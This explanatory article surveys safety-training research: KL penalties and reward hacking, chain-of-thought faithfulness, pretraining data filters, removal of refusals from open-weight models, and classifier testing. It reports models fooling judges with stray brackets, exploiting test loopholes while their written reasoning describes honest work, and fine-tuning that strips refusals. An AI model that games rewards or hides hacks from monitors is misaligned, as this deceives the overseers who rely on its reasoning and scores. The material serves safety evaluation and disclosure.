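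A program can stop training there without knowing the true score, by logging the KL and halting at a limit. Choosing the limit takes the same guesswork as choosing β. An experimenter should therefore save copies of both models throughout training and plot an independent measure of quality against drift. If the two curves coincide, a limit on drift would have worked as well as the penalty. Comparing the models at equal steps only shows what the penalty does for a developer who will run a fixed number of steps regardless.

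In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for its confidence in its own answers, a proxy that it can raise without getting better at programming. With a small KL penalty (β = 0.005), accuracy peaked at 15.0 percent and was still 13.0 percent at step 80. Without the penalty, accuracy was 9.3 percent at step 200. These figures can't show how much of the difference comes from the penalty, because the run without it had 120 more steps in which to deteriorate. The training curves do show the penalty slowing the growth of confidence, and the researchers conclude that it moderates the collapse without preventing it.

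Drift can be compared fairly only between runs that use the same method. Instead of training a model further, a developer can sample n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. This produces a drift of ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more drift for a similar gain. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike. Even within one method, some changes increase drift without affecting quality, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

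Gao and colleagues also warned that their result might depend on the training settings. PPO discourages each update from moving the model far from its recent versions, so it still restrained the model in their runs without a KL penalty. They could not explain why this restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. They tested the penalty with only one size of language model and one size of reward model.

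### Comparing each run at its best

A later ablation did find a benefit beyond early stopping. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared unrestrained training with three ways of restraining it. Two of these were the ordinary KL penalty and a KL penalty with reference resets. In a reference reset, the developer periodically replaces the frozen starting model with the current one, so that the penalty limits only the drift since the last reset.

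The third, gradient regularisation, penalises the steepness of the objective, measured by the squared length of its gradient. This steers training towards regions where small changes to the weights barely change the score, but it doesn't hold the model near its starting point. The researchers argue that a reward model's mistakes are often narrow peaks, such as when an odd layout earns a wrong answer a high score, and that training which avoids steep regions will tend to miss them.

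The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences for the reward models and later judged whether each trained model's answers beat a set of reference answers. They tuned the strength of each restraint and stopped each run early based on its win rate in training.

| Win rate against the reference answers | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
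|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No restraint | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty added 4 to 9 percentage points even though the unrestrained runs had also stopped early. The training method may explain part of the disagreement with Gao and colleagues, since Ackermann and colleagues used a simplified version of GRPO that lacked PPO's built-in limit on how far each update moves the model. The penalised runs also had more chances to do well, because an unrestrained run has no penalty strength to tune. Giving every condition the same number of attempts would remove that advantage, for instance by trying several learning rates (the size of each training step) for the unrestrained run.

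The study also shows that weakening a penalty and changing what it is anchored to can have different effects. In theory, several resets and a proportionally weaker penalty have the same best possible model. In practice, when the researchers trained the one-billion-parameter model Pythia to summarise posts, resets raised its win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, and no fixed β did as well. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, resets made no difference (82.0 percent, against 82.5 without them). Someone who tested only smaller values of β on Pythia might have concluded that the penalty could not be improved.

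Gradient regularisation performed best at all three sizes and used no KL penalty. In the researchers' mathematics experiments, it lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small addition to the 7.4 seconds the model spent generating answers. However, a reward model could also be wrong over a broad, flat region, and the method would then pull training towards the mistake. The researchers did not observe this, but their method does not protect against it.

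### Why rule-checked training often omits the penalty

Developers of reasoning models increasingly train on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests to pass. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument for dropping the KL penalty on such tasks. A learned reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, so it makes sense to keep the language model producing similar answers. A rule that compares the final answer with the correct one stays accurate however much the model changes. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computing needed to run the frozen starting model.

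*DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began, so a penalty on drift works against the purpose of the training. Its results are weak evidence on this point. The recipe raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 50 points, but the report credits the rise to five other changes, and its step-by-step list of gains has no entry for removing the penalty.

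Ackermann and colleagues tested the KL penalty directly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained two sizes of Qwen 2.5, first with a fixed rule that checked the final answer and its format, and then with a language model judging correctness instead of the rule. The judge received the problem, the correct answer and Qwen's response, and scored the response from 1 to 5.

| Correct answers after training | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
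|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. The smaller model's results are averages over three runs, and the gap is much larger than the variation between runs. A developer with a reliable rule therefore has good reason to leave the penalty out.

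Developers still differ on whether to use a KL penalty. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that DeepSeek-R1 kept one. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of the Kimi models kept one for stability, while those of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it. Dymetman sees the penalty more as a way to specify which mixture of answers the model should end up giving than as a restraint. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't specify that mixture, because a model that always repeats one accepted answer scores as well as one that gives many. For RLHF, Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of restraint as of 2026.

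### When removing it leads to reward hacking

Without the KL penalty, the smaller Qwen model learned to fool the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while the model's real accuracy peaked early and then fell. The larger model's accuracy ended at 1.9 percent without the penalty, far below where it had started, but reached 55.5 percent with it. The judge was a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably be harder to fool. However, this judge was given the correct answer and still gave high scores to wrong answers.

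Other learned checkers have failed in similar ways. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a model against a checker of the same size that they had built to recognise correct mathematical answers. The model learned to pass by writing a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or long meaningless text, and training eventually collapsed. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found that training on a preference reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score in clinical counselling and creative writing, while results on outside tests eventually declined.

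Baldo and colleagues responded by penalising particular behaviours rather than drift in general. During training, a language model periodically read the answers and wrote penalties for bad behaviours that the reward model seemed to encourage. A judge then applied these penalties to every answer. The method allowed longer training and gave better results on the outside tests. It still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had found.

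Fixed rules can have loopholes too. A set of tests may accept a program that does the wrong thing in cases nobody tested. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how this leads to reward hacking. If training makes wrongly accepted answers more common, the average reward can rise while real performance falls. The paper proposes auditing some of the answers and using the results in training to distinguish correct accepted answers from incorrect ones.

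The KL penalty has no such information, and this limits what it can do. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result about the objective. The best model under the penalty gives each answer a probability of

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Two answers with the same reward have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so the odds between them stay as they were in the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10 percent of the time, and rejected answers 50 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for accepted answers and β = 0.3, the factor is about 28. The correct answer rises to 77 percent and the accepted wrong answer to 19 percent, so the odds between them are still four to one. Weakening the penalty removes the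 remaining rejected answers, but the correct answer can never exceed 80 percent at this optimum.

Ordinary training without the penalty can make those odds better or worse. Li and colleagues studied this in a network of about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The network was small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong number. Before reinforcement learning, the wrong number accounted for 13 percent of the combined probability of the two accepted answers.

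When each wrong number was accepted for only one problem, training without a penalty cut this share to about 3 percent. The model uses the same weights for all 64 problems, so learning to avoid the number on the 63 problems where it was not accepted also made it rarer on the one where it was. When the same wrong number was accepted for every problem, training on the other problems did not make it rarer, and its average share rose to 16 percent. The difference was much larger with GRPO. The share fell by 10 percentage points with the narrow loophole and rose by 66 with the universal one.

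The researchers then added the penalty to training with the narrow loophole. Raising β to 0.3 brought the share of wrongly accepted answers back to its original level and reduced accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent, averaged over ten runs. The penalty had kept the model making the starting model's mistakes. It helps only if the starting model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach without it.

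A network this small is very different from a commercial language model, and the researchers had planted the wrong answers in it beforehand. Still, the experiment gives a plausible reason to think that removing the penalty is dangerous when the same trick earns a reward on many different tasks. The brackets that fooled the judge in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment may be one such trick, whereas a model would be much less likely to learn to exploit a faulty test for a single programming problem. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a checker, each of which removed the same number of errors. The repair that closed the universal loophole left the model up to 38 points more accurate than the other.

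In the same study, a single pair of runs, with and without the penalty, could have supported very different conclusions. With the universal loophole, the final share of wrongly accepted answers ranged from 2 to 56 percent across ten runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Tripling the learning rate raised the average increase from 3 points to 60. The researchers chose a learning rate without looking at true accuracy, which a real developer wouldn't know. They took the smallest rate whose final reward was within 0.001 of the best, a rule that others can apply and check.

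### What the penalty does to written reasoning

Even where the penalty doesn't change how often a model hacks, it can affect whether anyone notices. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use this text, called a chain of thought, to monitor them. In *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (June 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined how the penalty affects the chain of thought.

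The researchers trained Olmo-3-32b, an open-weight model, on programming problems so hard that it solved fewer than 2 percent of them. The tests had three loopholes. In the instructions, the researchers told the model about the loopholes and asked it not to use them, but the reward depended only on passing the tests. They trained the model three times with a KL penalty and three times without, keeping everything else the same.

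The models learned to exploit the loopholes in both conditions. Without the penalty, their reasoning generally described this. With the penalty, their reasoning was consistently less faithful to what they did. For example, a model might describe an honest attempt at the problem and then submit a hack. In one pair of runs with another model, Qwen-2.5-32b, the reasoning was unfaithful about 70 percent of the time without the penalty and nearly 100 percent with it.

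The researchers attribute this to the hacks being simple enough to carry out without reasoning about them. The reward therefore doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning, but the KL penalty does, because it applies to every token the model writes. The penalty pulls the text back towards the starting model's usual style, which reads like someone honestly working on the problem. It had this effect even though it made up only 2 to 3 percent of the total loss.

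Two further runs support this account. When the researchers applied the KL penalty only to the submitted code and not to the reasoning, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half. When they kept the full KL penalty but deducted 0.5 points for unfaithful reasoning (a successful hack earned 4 points), the reasoning became almost entirely faithful. They are unsure whether training on faithfulness is wise, since a model might learn to satisfy the faithfulness judge without being more open.

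An ablation that counted only hacks would have given little reason to prefer either setting. The difference appears only when the experiment also measures how well a monitor can read the model's reasoning. The two safeguards interact, because the penalty weakens the monitor. UK AISI argues that companies which say they don't train on a model's reasoning should therefore disclose whether they use a KL penalty. It is unclear how often the effect occurs in commercial training, because the models in this experiment knew the loopholes in advance and could earn almost no reward without hacking, and the leading companies don't publish whether they use the penalty.

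Removing the penalty also had a drawback. The models whose reasoning openly described the hacks gave misaligned responses about three times as often in separate tests. The same was true of the model that kept the penalty but lost points for unfaithful reasoning, so the increase seems to come with the open reasoning rather than the missing penalty. The researchers suggest that a model which reasons explicitly about cheating may absorb the bad behaviour more deeply and carry it into other situations. If so, a developer who drops the penalty to keep the reasoning readable needs to test the model on tasks very different from those it learned to cheat on.

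## Removing safeguards built into a model: data filters and refusals

A developer can set the KL penalty to zero before training, but its effects on a finished model are in the weights and can't simply be switched off. The same is true of data filters and trained refusals. To see what a model would be like without one of these safeguards, an experimenter can train a second model without it or try to undo it in the finished model.

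### Training a twin or altering the finished model

A twin is a second model that researchers train in the same way as the first, but without one safeguard. Any difference between the two models is the safeguard's effect, apart from chance variation between training runs. Training a twin is the only direct way to measure a data filter's effect, because examining the filtered model can't show what it would have learned from the removed documents.

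The drawback is having to train the model twice. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens. They used only 305 million tokens, about 1,800 times fewer, to try to teach the filtered models the missing biology. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attempt costs about $50 in computing. At the same price per token, training each second model would cost about $90,000, and training a second version of a leading commercial model would cost far more. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (2025) that this kind of work is rare in public research because it is slow and expensive, and that the companies that could afford it reveal little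 about their pre-training.

Altering a finished model takes much less compute than training a new one, but it answers a different question, namely what someone with the weights could get out of the model. To test refusals, the experimenter removes the model's tendency to refuse and measures what it can then do. For a data filter, the nearest equivalent is to train the model on the missing material and record how much training it needs to match an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. Either result depends on the experimenter's skill and budget, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that a better one would fail. The alteration can also damage the model, so a low score afterwards may not mean that the original lacked the ability.

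Some newer training methods might make twin models cheaper to train. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that confine hazardous knowledge to a small part of the weights. The developer can later delete that part, so one training run produces a model with the knowledge and a model without it. However, Anthropic has not tried GRAM, its method for switching off knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, on its largest models. It also warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

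### What filtering removed in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that had little knowledge of the biology behind weapons but kept their other abilities. They had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the subject. A simple program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. It flagged 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase with more specialised text.

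The strong filter discarded every flagged document. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it rated harmless, which reduced the share removed to about 5 percent. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that all the models had the same number of training tokens. Even when the pipeline used the classifier in both phases, it added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

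To measure hazardous knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Its four-choice questions are easy to game: always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. One left out every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The other measured how probable each answer was as a continuation of the question, without showing the choices together. Guessing scores about 25 percent on both.

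| | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, choices shown | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

When the answers were scored separately, the strong filter reduced the model's score to the level of guessing. When the model was shown the choices, each filter removed only about half of the score above guessing. Some of the remaining score probably reflects skill at multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology, but the gap between the two versions shows how much a filter's apparent value can depend on the test format.

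The weakly filtered model also scored higher than the unfiltered one on the general tests, but nearly all of that gain came from one reading test, LAMBADA, where the score rose from 47 to 54 percent. The gain can't be credited to the filter, because the researchers had replaced the discarded documents in the final phase with other scientific text. They also trained only one model for each setting, so the results don't show how much two runs of the same recipe would differ.

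Anthropic has run a similar experiment on knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 percent relative to guessing. Accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. If guessing scores 25 percent, the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing, and the filter removed 2.9 of those points. Because the relative reduction sounds larger than the absolute one, a report on a filter should give both, together with the score for guessing.

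### What filtering failed to stop

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas defences added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred. One such defence is circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

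Circuit breaking was better than filtering at preventing a model from using hazardous text it was given. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models being tested each question with the abstract that contained its answer. The filtered models answered well, because filtering limits what a model learns in training but doesn't stop it from using text it is given. Models with circuit breaking did much worse, as intended. Combining the two defences protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination worked when the researchers both trained the model on hazardous papers and gave it the relevant text.

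A data filter may do little to limit an agent that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the agent's help would also be worth less, since the user could run the same search. This applies more to finding a single fact than to a task that requires combining many sources.

The researchers also added false documents about hazardous biology to the training data, hoping to make the knowledge even harder to restore. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the test questions.

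Filtering training data may work only for removing knowledge. Other teams have removed toxic text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but not to be insulting, so removing examples of insults doesn't take away anything it needs to insult people.

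Filters also affect the refusals that developers train later. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed either whole medical documents from the training data or only the medical words and phrases within documents. They then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical words and phrases refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who compared these filters only by how much knowledge they removed would miss their effect on refusals.

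### How durable a filter has to be

O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps, but someone who has the weights can continue. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences meant to protect a model's safety training from harmful fine-tuning. They continued the attack for three passes through the harmful data, and in all 72 runs with a defence, the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. These defences were not data filters, but the result shows why a study of durability should report how a model changes throughout the attack rather than whether it passes at a fixed limit.

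O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power is a weak barrier, since someone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The WMDP collection of papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly dangerous material might take more money and expertise. This argument is weaker when the data removed by the filter is public.

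Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The developers of two well-known biological models left many viruses out of the training data to make the models less useful for designing dangerous viruses. According to UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify publishing a model's weights. But most of the missing sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered models on these sequences and restored the lost performance for less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model.

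The advantage of filtering over later defences also varies. Rathi and Radford compared their filters with unlearning, in which developers try to erase knowledge from a finished model. In their largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after filtering out medical words as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after filtering out medical documents. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered out whole documents, but found a more than tenfold advantage over later defences. The advantage therefore seems to depend on the subject, the filter and the attack.

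Actively suppressing knowledge during pre-training may work better than only filtering it out. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and also added training steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

### Whether small twins predict large models

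Because twins are expensive to train, researchers train small ones and hope the results apply to larger models. The evidence so far suggests that filters remove more knowledge from larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, removing medical words was equivalent to cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000, and removing medical documents by a factor of about 30. Both factors were smaller for smaller models.

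Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured how well each model ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking. The filter lowered this correlation by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. It made no statistically significant difference at the three smaller sizes. Performance on non-viral proteins improved with model size by almost the same amount with and without the filter.

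The effect grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster than the filtered ones. Comparing a small filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart can therefore make a useful filter look ineffective. If neither model is large enough to perform a task, they will score about the same whatever the filter removed. Rathi and Radford had this problem with medical exam questions and could only use their 1.8-billion-parameter models for that comparison.

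The filter's effect also varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses accounted for about 78 percent of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences. The filter had almost no effect on performance for mutations in the family that includes influenza, so the average is of little use to a biosecurity official concerned with influenza.

Small twins are less reliable for predicting how hard a filter will be to undo in a larger model. The share of the original training data needed to undo the filter rose with model size in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models but fell in Rathi and Radford's models. The training recipes may explain part of this disagreement, since Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

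The trend towards more effective filters might even reverse. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that a filter misses, or from examples in a prompt. This remains untested, because no public twin experiment has used models close to the size of the leading ones.

One comparison at commercial scale found no effect from reducing biology data. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, an open-weight model, but not when training o4-mini. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from both models and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This wasn't a true twin experiment, because the two models could have differed in many other ways. Half of a large biology dataset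 may also be enough to learn most of what it contains. The result is a reason not to assume that any reduction in hazardous data will reduce hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't conflict with experiments that removed nearly all of the hazardous data.

### The safety gap

A refusal leaves the knowledge in place, so researchers can study it by comparing a model before and after its removal. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, did this at the research organisation FAR.AI with two families of open-weight models: Llama 3, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion. They estimated each model's effective dangerous capability as

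$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

E is accuracy, the share of WMDP questions the model answers correctly, multiplied by compliance, the share of openly dangerous requests it goes along with. The safety gap is E without the safeguards minus E with them. For example, if a model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly and complies with 4 percent of the requests, E is 0.80 × 0.04, or about 0.03. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 90 percent and lowers accuracy to 78 percent, E becomes 0.70 and the safety gap is 0.67.

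Most of the original Llama models complied with less than 5 percent of the dangerous biology requests. After the researchers removed the refusals, compliance rose to as much as 95 percent, while accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy ranged from about 55 percent for the smallest model to 85 percent for the largest, so the safety gap widened with size. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern. For most of the original models, E stayed below 0.05 at every size. Someone who tested only the models as released would have seen almost no sign that the larger ones could do more harm without their refusals.

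Data filters lower the accuracy factor in this product and refusals lower the compliance factor, so a filtered model remains less accurate after someone removes its refusals.

The product is only a rough measure, partly because it includes correct guesses. A model guessing at random on four-choice questions would still score 25 percent, and with 90 percent compliance its E would be 0.23. Measured as a share of the possible gain over guessing, the smallest Llama model scored 40 percent and the largest 80 percent, a wider gap than between their raw scores. The smallest model's raw score of 55 percent is also not far above the 46 percent that O'Brien and colleagues got by always picking the longest answer. E is also reliable only if the model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the test's mild questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that E will be too high if the dangerous requests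 are harder.

Removing refusals can also make a model worse at other things. Of the two removal methods Dombrowski and colleagues used, one lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, and the other had almost no effect. The damage did not show up in accuracy on the multiple-choice test. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for altered models, counts a removal as successful only if the model complies more and keeps most of its general abilities. Otherwise, a badly damaged model that agrees to everything would look like the most dangerous one.

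### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals, then trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They used OpenAI's own training methods and assumed an attacker with technical experts and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This worst-case fine-tuning goes further than measuring a safety gap because it tries to add dangerous abilities as well as uncover existing ones.

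OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the test. The first is whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second is whether the release would substantially advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it scored above the human expert baseline of 20 percent. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for this skill. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored one point higher than a version of o3 that didn't refuse on one test and lower on the others.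 OpenAI had already rated o3 below High, and its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss was also below High.

In hacking, the attempt changed very little, because the model's ability, rather than any safeguard, limited the harm it could do. The original gpt-oss refused none of the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Additional training improved its results on professional-level puzzles by no more than chance could explain. In the simulated networks, the model completed no tasks unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

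OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and found that on most biology tests one of them already scored about as well. OpenAI gave gpt-oss additional training that it did not give the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

The test could also have missed ways of making gpt-oss more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues mention that an attacker might train it on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They did not try this, so their worst case left that safeguard in place. The conclusion also applies only to the models of August 2025. Any later release needs its own test, because the model and the alternatives available to an attacker will have changed.

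### Effective, easy to remove, or hiding a dangerous model

Studies of built-in safeguards can find that a safeguard works while it is in place, that it is easy to remove, or that the model would be dangerous without it. People often confuse these three findings, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

| | Works while in place | Easy to remove | Dangerous without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in most Llama 3 models | Yes, with under 5% compliance | Yes | Unclear, since the evidence is a test of mild questions |
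| Refusals in gpt-oss, for biology | Yes, on openly dangerous questions | Yes, for OpenAI's researchers | Below OpenAI's High level in 2025 |
| Data filter in *Deep Ignorance* | Yes, unless someone supplies the missing text | Harder than refusals, but cheap for someone with the right data | Not tested, and unlikely in models this weak |

The ease of removing a safeguard doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, and assuming that it does is the most common mistake. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview, the biologist Steph Guerra says her team found that several open-weight models had abilities comparable to those of the leading models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and trivial. But she describes getting information from a model as one small step towards an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release the agent,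 and researchers can't easily test how much a model would help with the whole process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards, though the few who have both remain a concern.

A high refusal rate does not prove that a model is safe. For a closed model, it may be a reasonable first approximation of safety, as long as the developer keeps the weights secure and nobody finds a way around the refusals. But people can alter an open-weight model to remove its refusals, so its refusal rate mainly describes how it will respond to users who don't want to alter it.

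### Publishing results before and after mitigation

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should therefore publish test results both with and without safeguards. The results without safeguards indicate what to prepare for if somebody steals the weights or gets past the refusals. The results with safeguards show whether those safeguards work in ordinary use and under attack. Outsiders need both sets of results to tell strong refusals from weak abilities. This distinction becomes important with the next version, which may be more capable but have the same refusals.

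Bowen and colleagues' review of seven AI systems in 2025 found that OpenAI had published results both with and without safeguards for its model o1. Anthropic had published results for versions of Claude with few refusals but not for the released versions, and Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Developers of open-weight models had published less, although those models' safeguards are the easiest to remove. Bowen and colleagues recommend that companies at least disclose whether a model without safeguards exceeds a danger threshold set in advance. They also want government institutes to test such models directly under strict security, so the public doesn't have to rely on a company's own account.

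Publishing detailed results could help attackers choose a model or a method, so researchers have withheld the parts most useful to attackers. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and did not release the altered models. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, the removed data and the code for restoring the lost abilities. Researchers can usually publish scores and test conditions without releasing this material.

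The phrase "before mitigation" also needs a precise meaning. Developers can remove refusals from a finished model, but restoring what a data filter removed takes further training. A company's "before mitigation" result may come from a model trained on filtered data, as it did for gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their training data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. For outsiders to judge such a filter, the developer would have to publish those details and results from a matching model trained without the filter, even if that model were small.

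## Testing the filters around a running model

Testing a classifier doesn't require a second model, but switching it off for the public would expose people to whatever it had been blocking. Developers therefore use tests that don't reduce users' protection. They can attack a private copy of the system with the filter on and off, or run old conversations through a new filter. They can also run the new filter on live traffic and record what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. This is called silent running.

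### Attack sets, replay and silent running

An attack set is a collection of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The experimenter sends each prompt to the system twice, first with the filter off and then with it on, and grades the answers. This is the only practical way to measure how many attacks a filter stops, because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. The result depends heavily on who wrote the prompts. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn that hand-written, synthetic or adversarial prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests.

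In a replay, the developer runs recorded conversations again with one component changed. In OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, that component is the model. OpenAI removes identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, has a new model write the answers, and counts 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the study covered roughly 1.3 million conversations and four models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they could look at real usage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* focuses on behaviours whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For these, replay gave better forecasts than the previous model's rates in 8 of 11 cases, and better forecasts than a set of challenging prompts in 4 of 4. The models also judged replayed conversations to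 be tests about as often as real ones.

Replaying recorded conversations through a new filter shows which ordinary ones it would block. The results for a conversation become unreliable after the first block, because the user's next recorded message responds to an answer that the new filter would have withheld. The sample can also be skewed, since OpenAI replays only the conversations of users who allow it to use their data.

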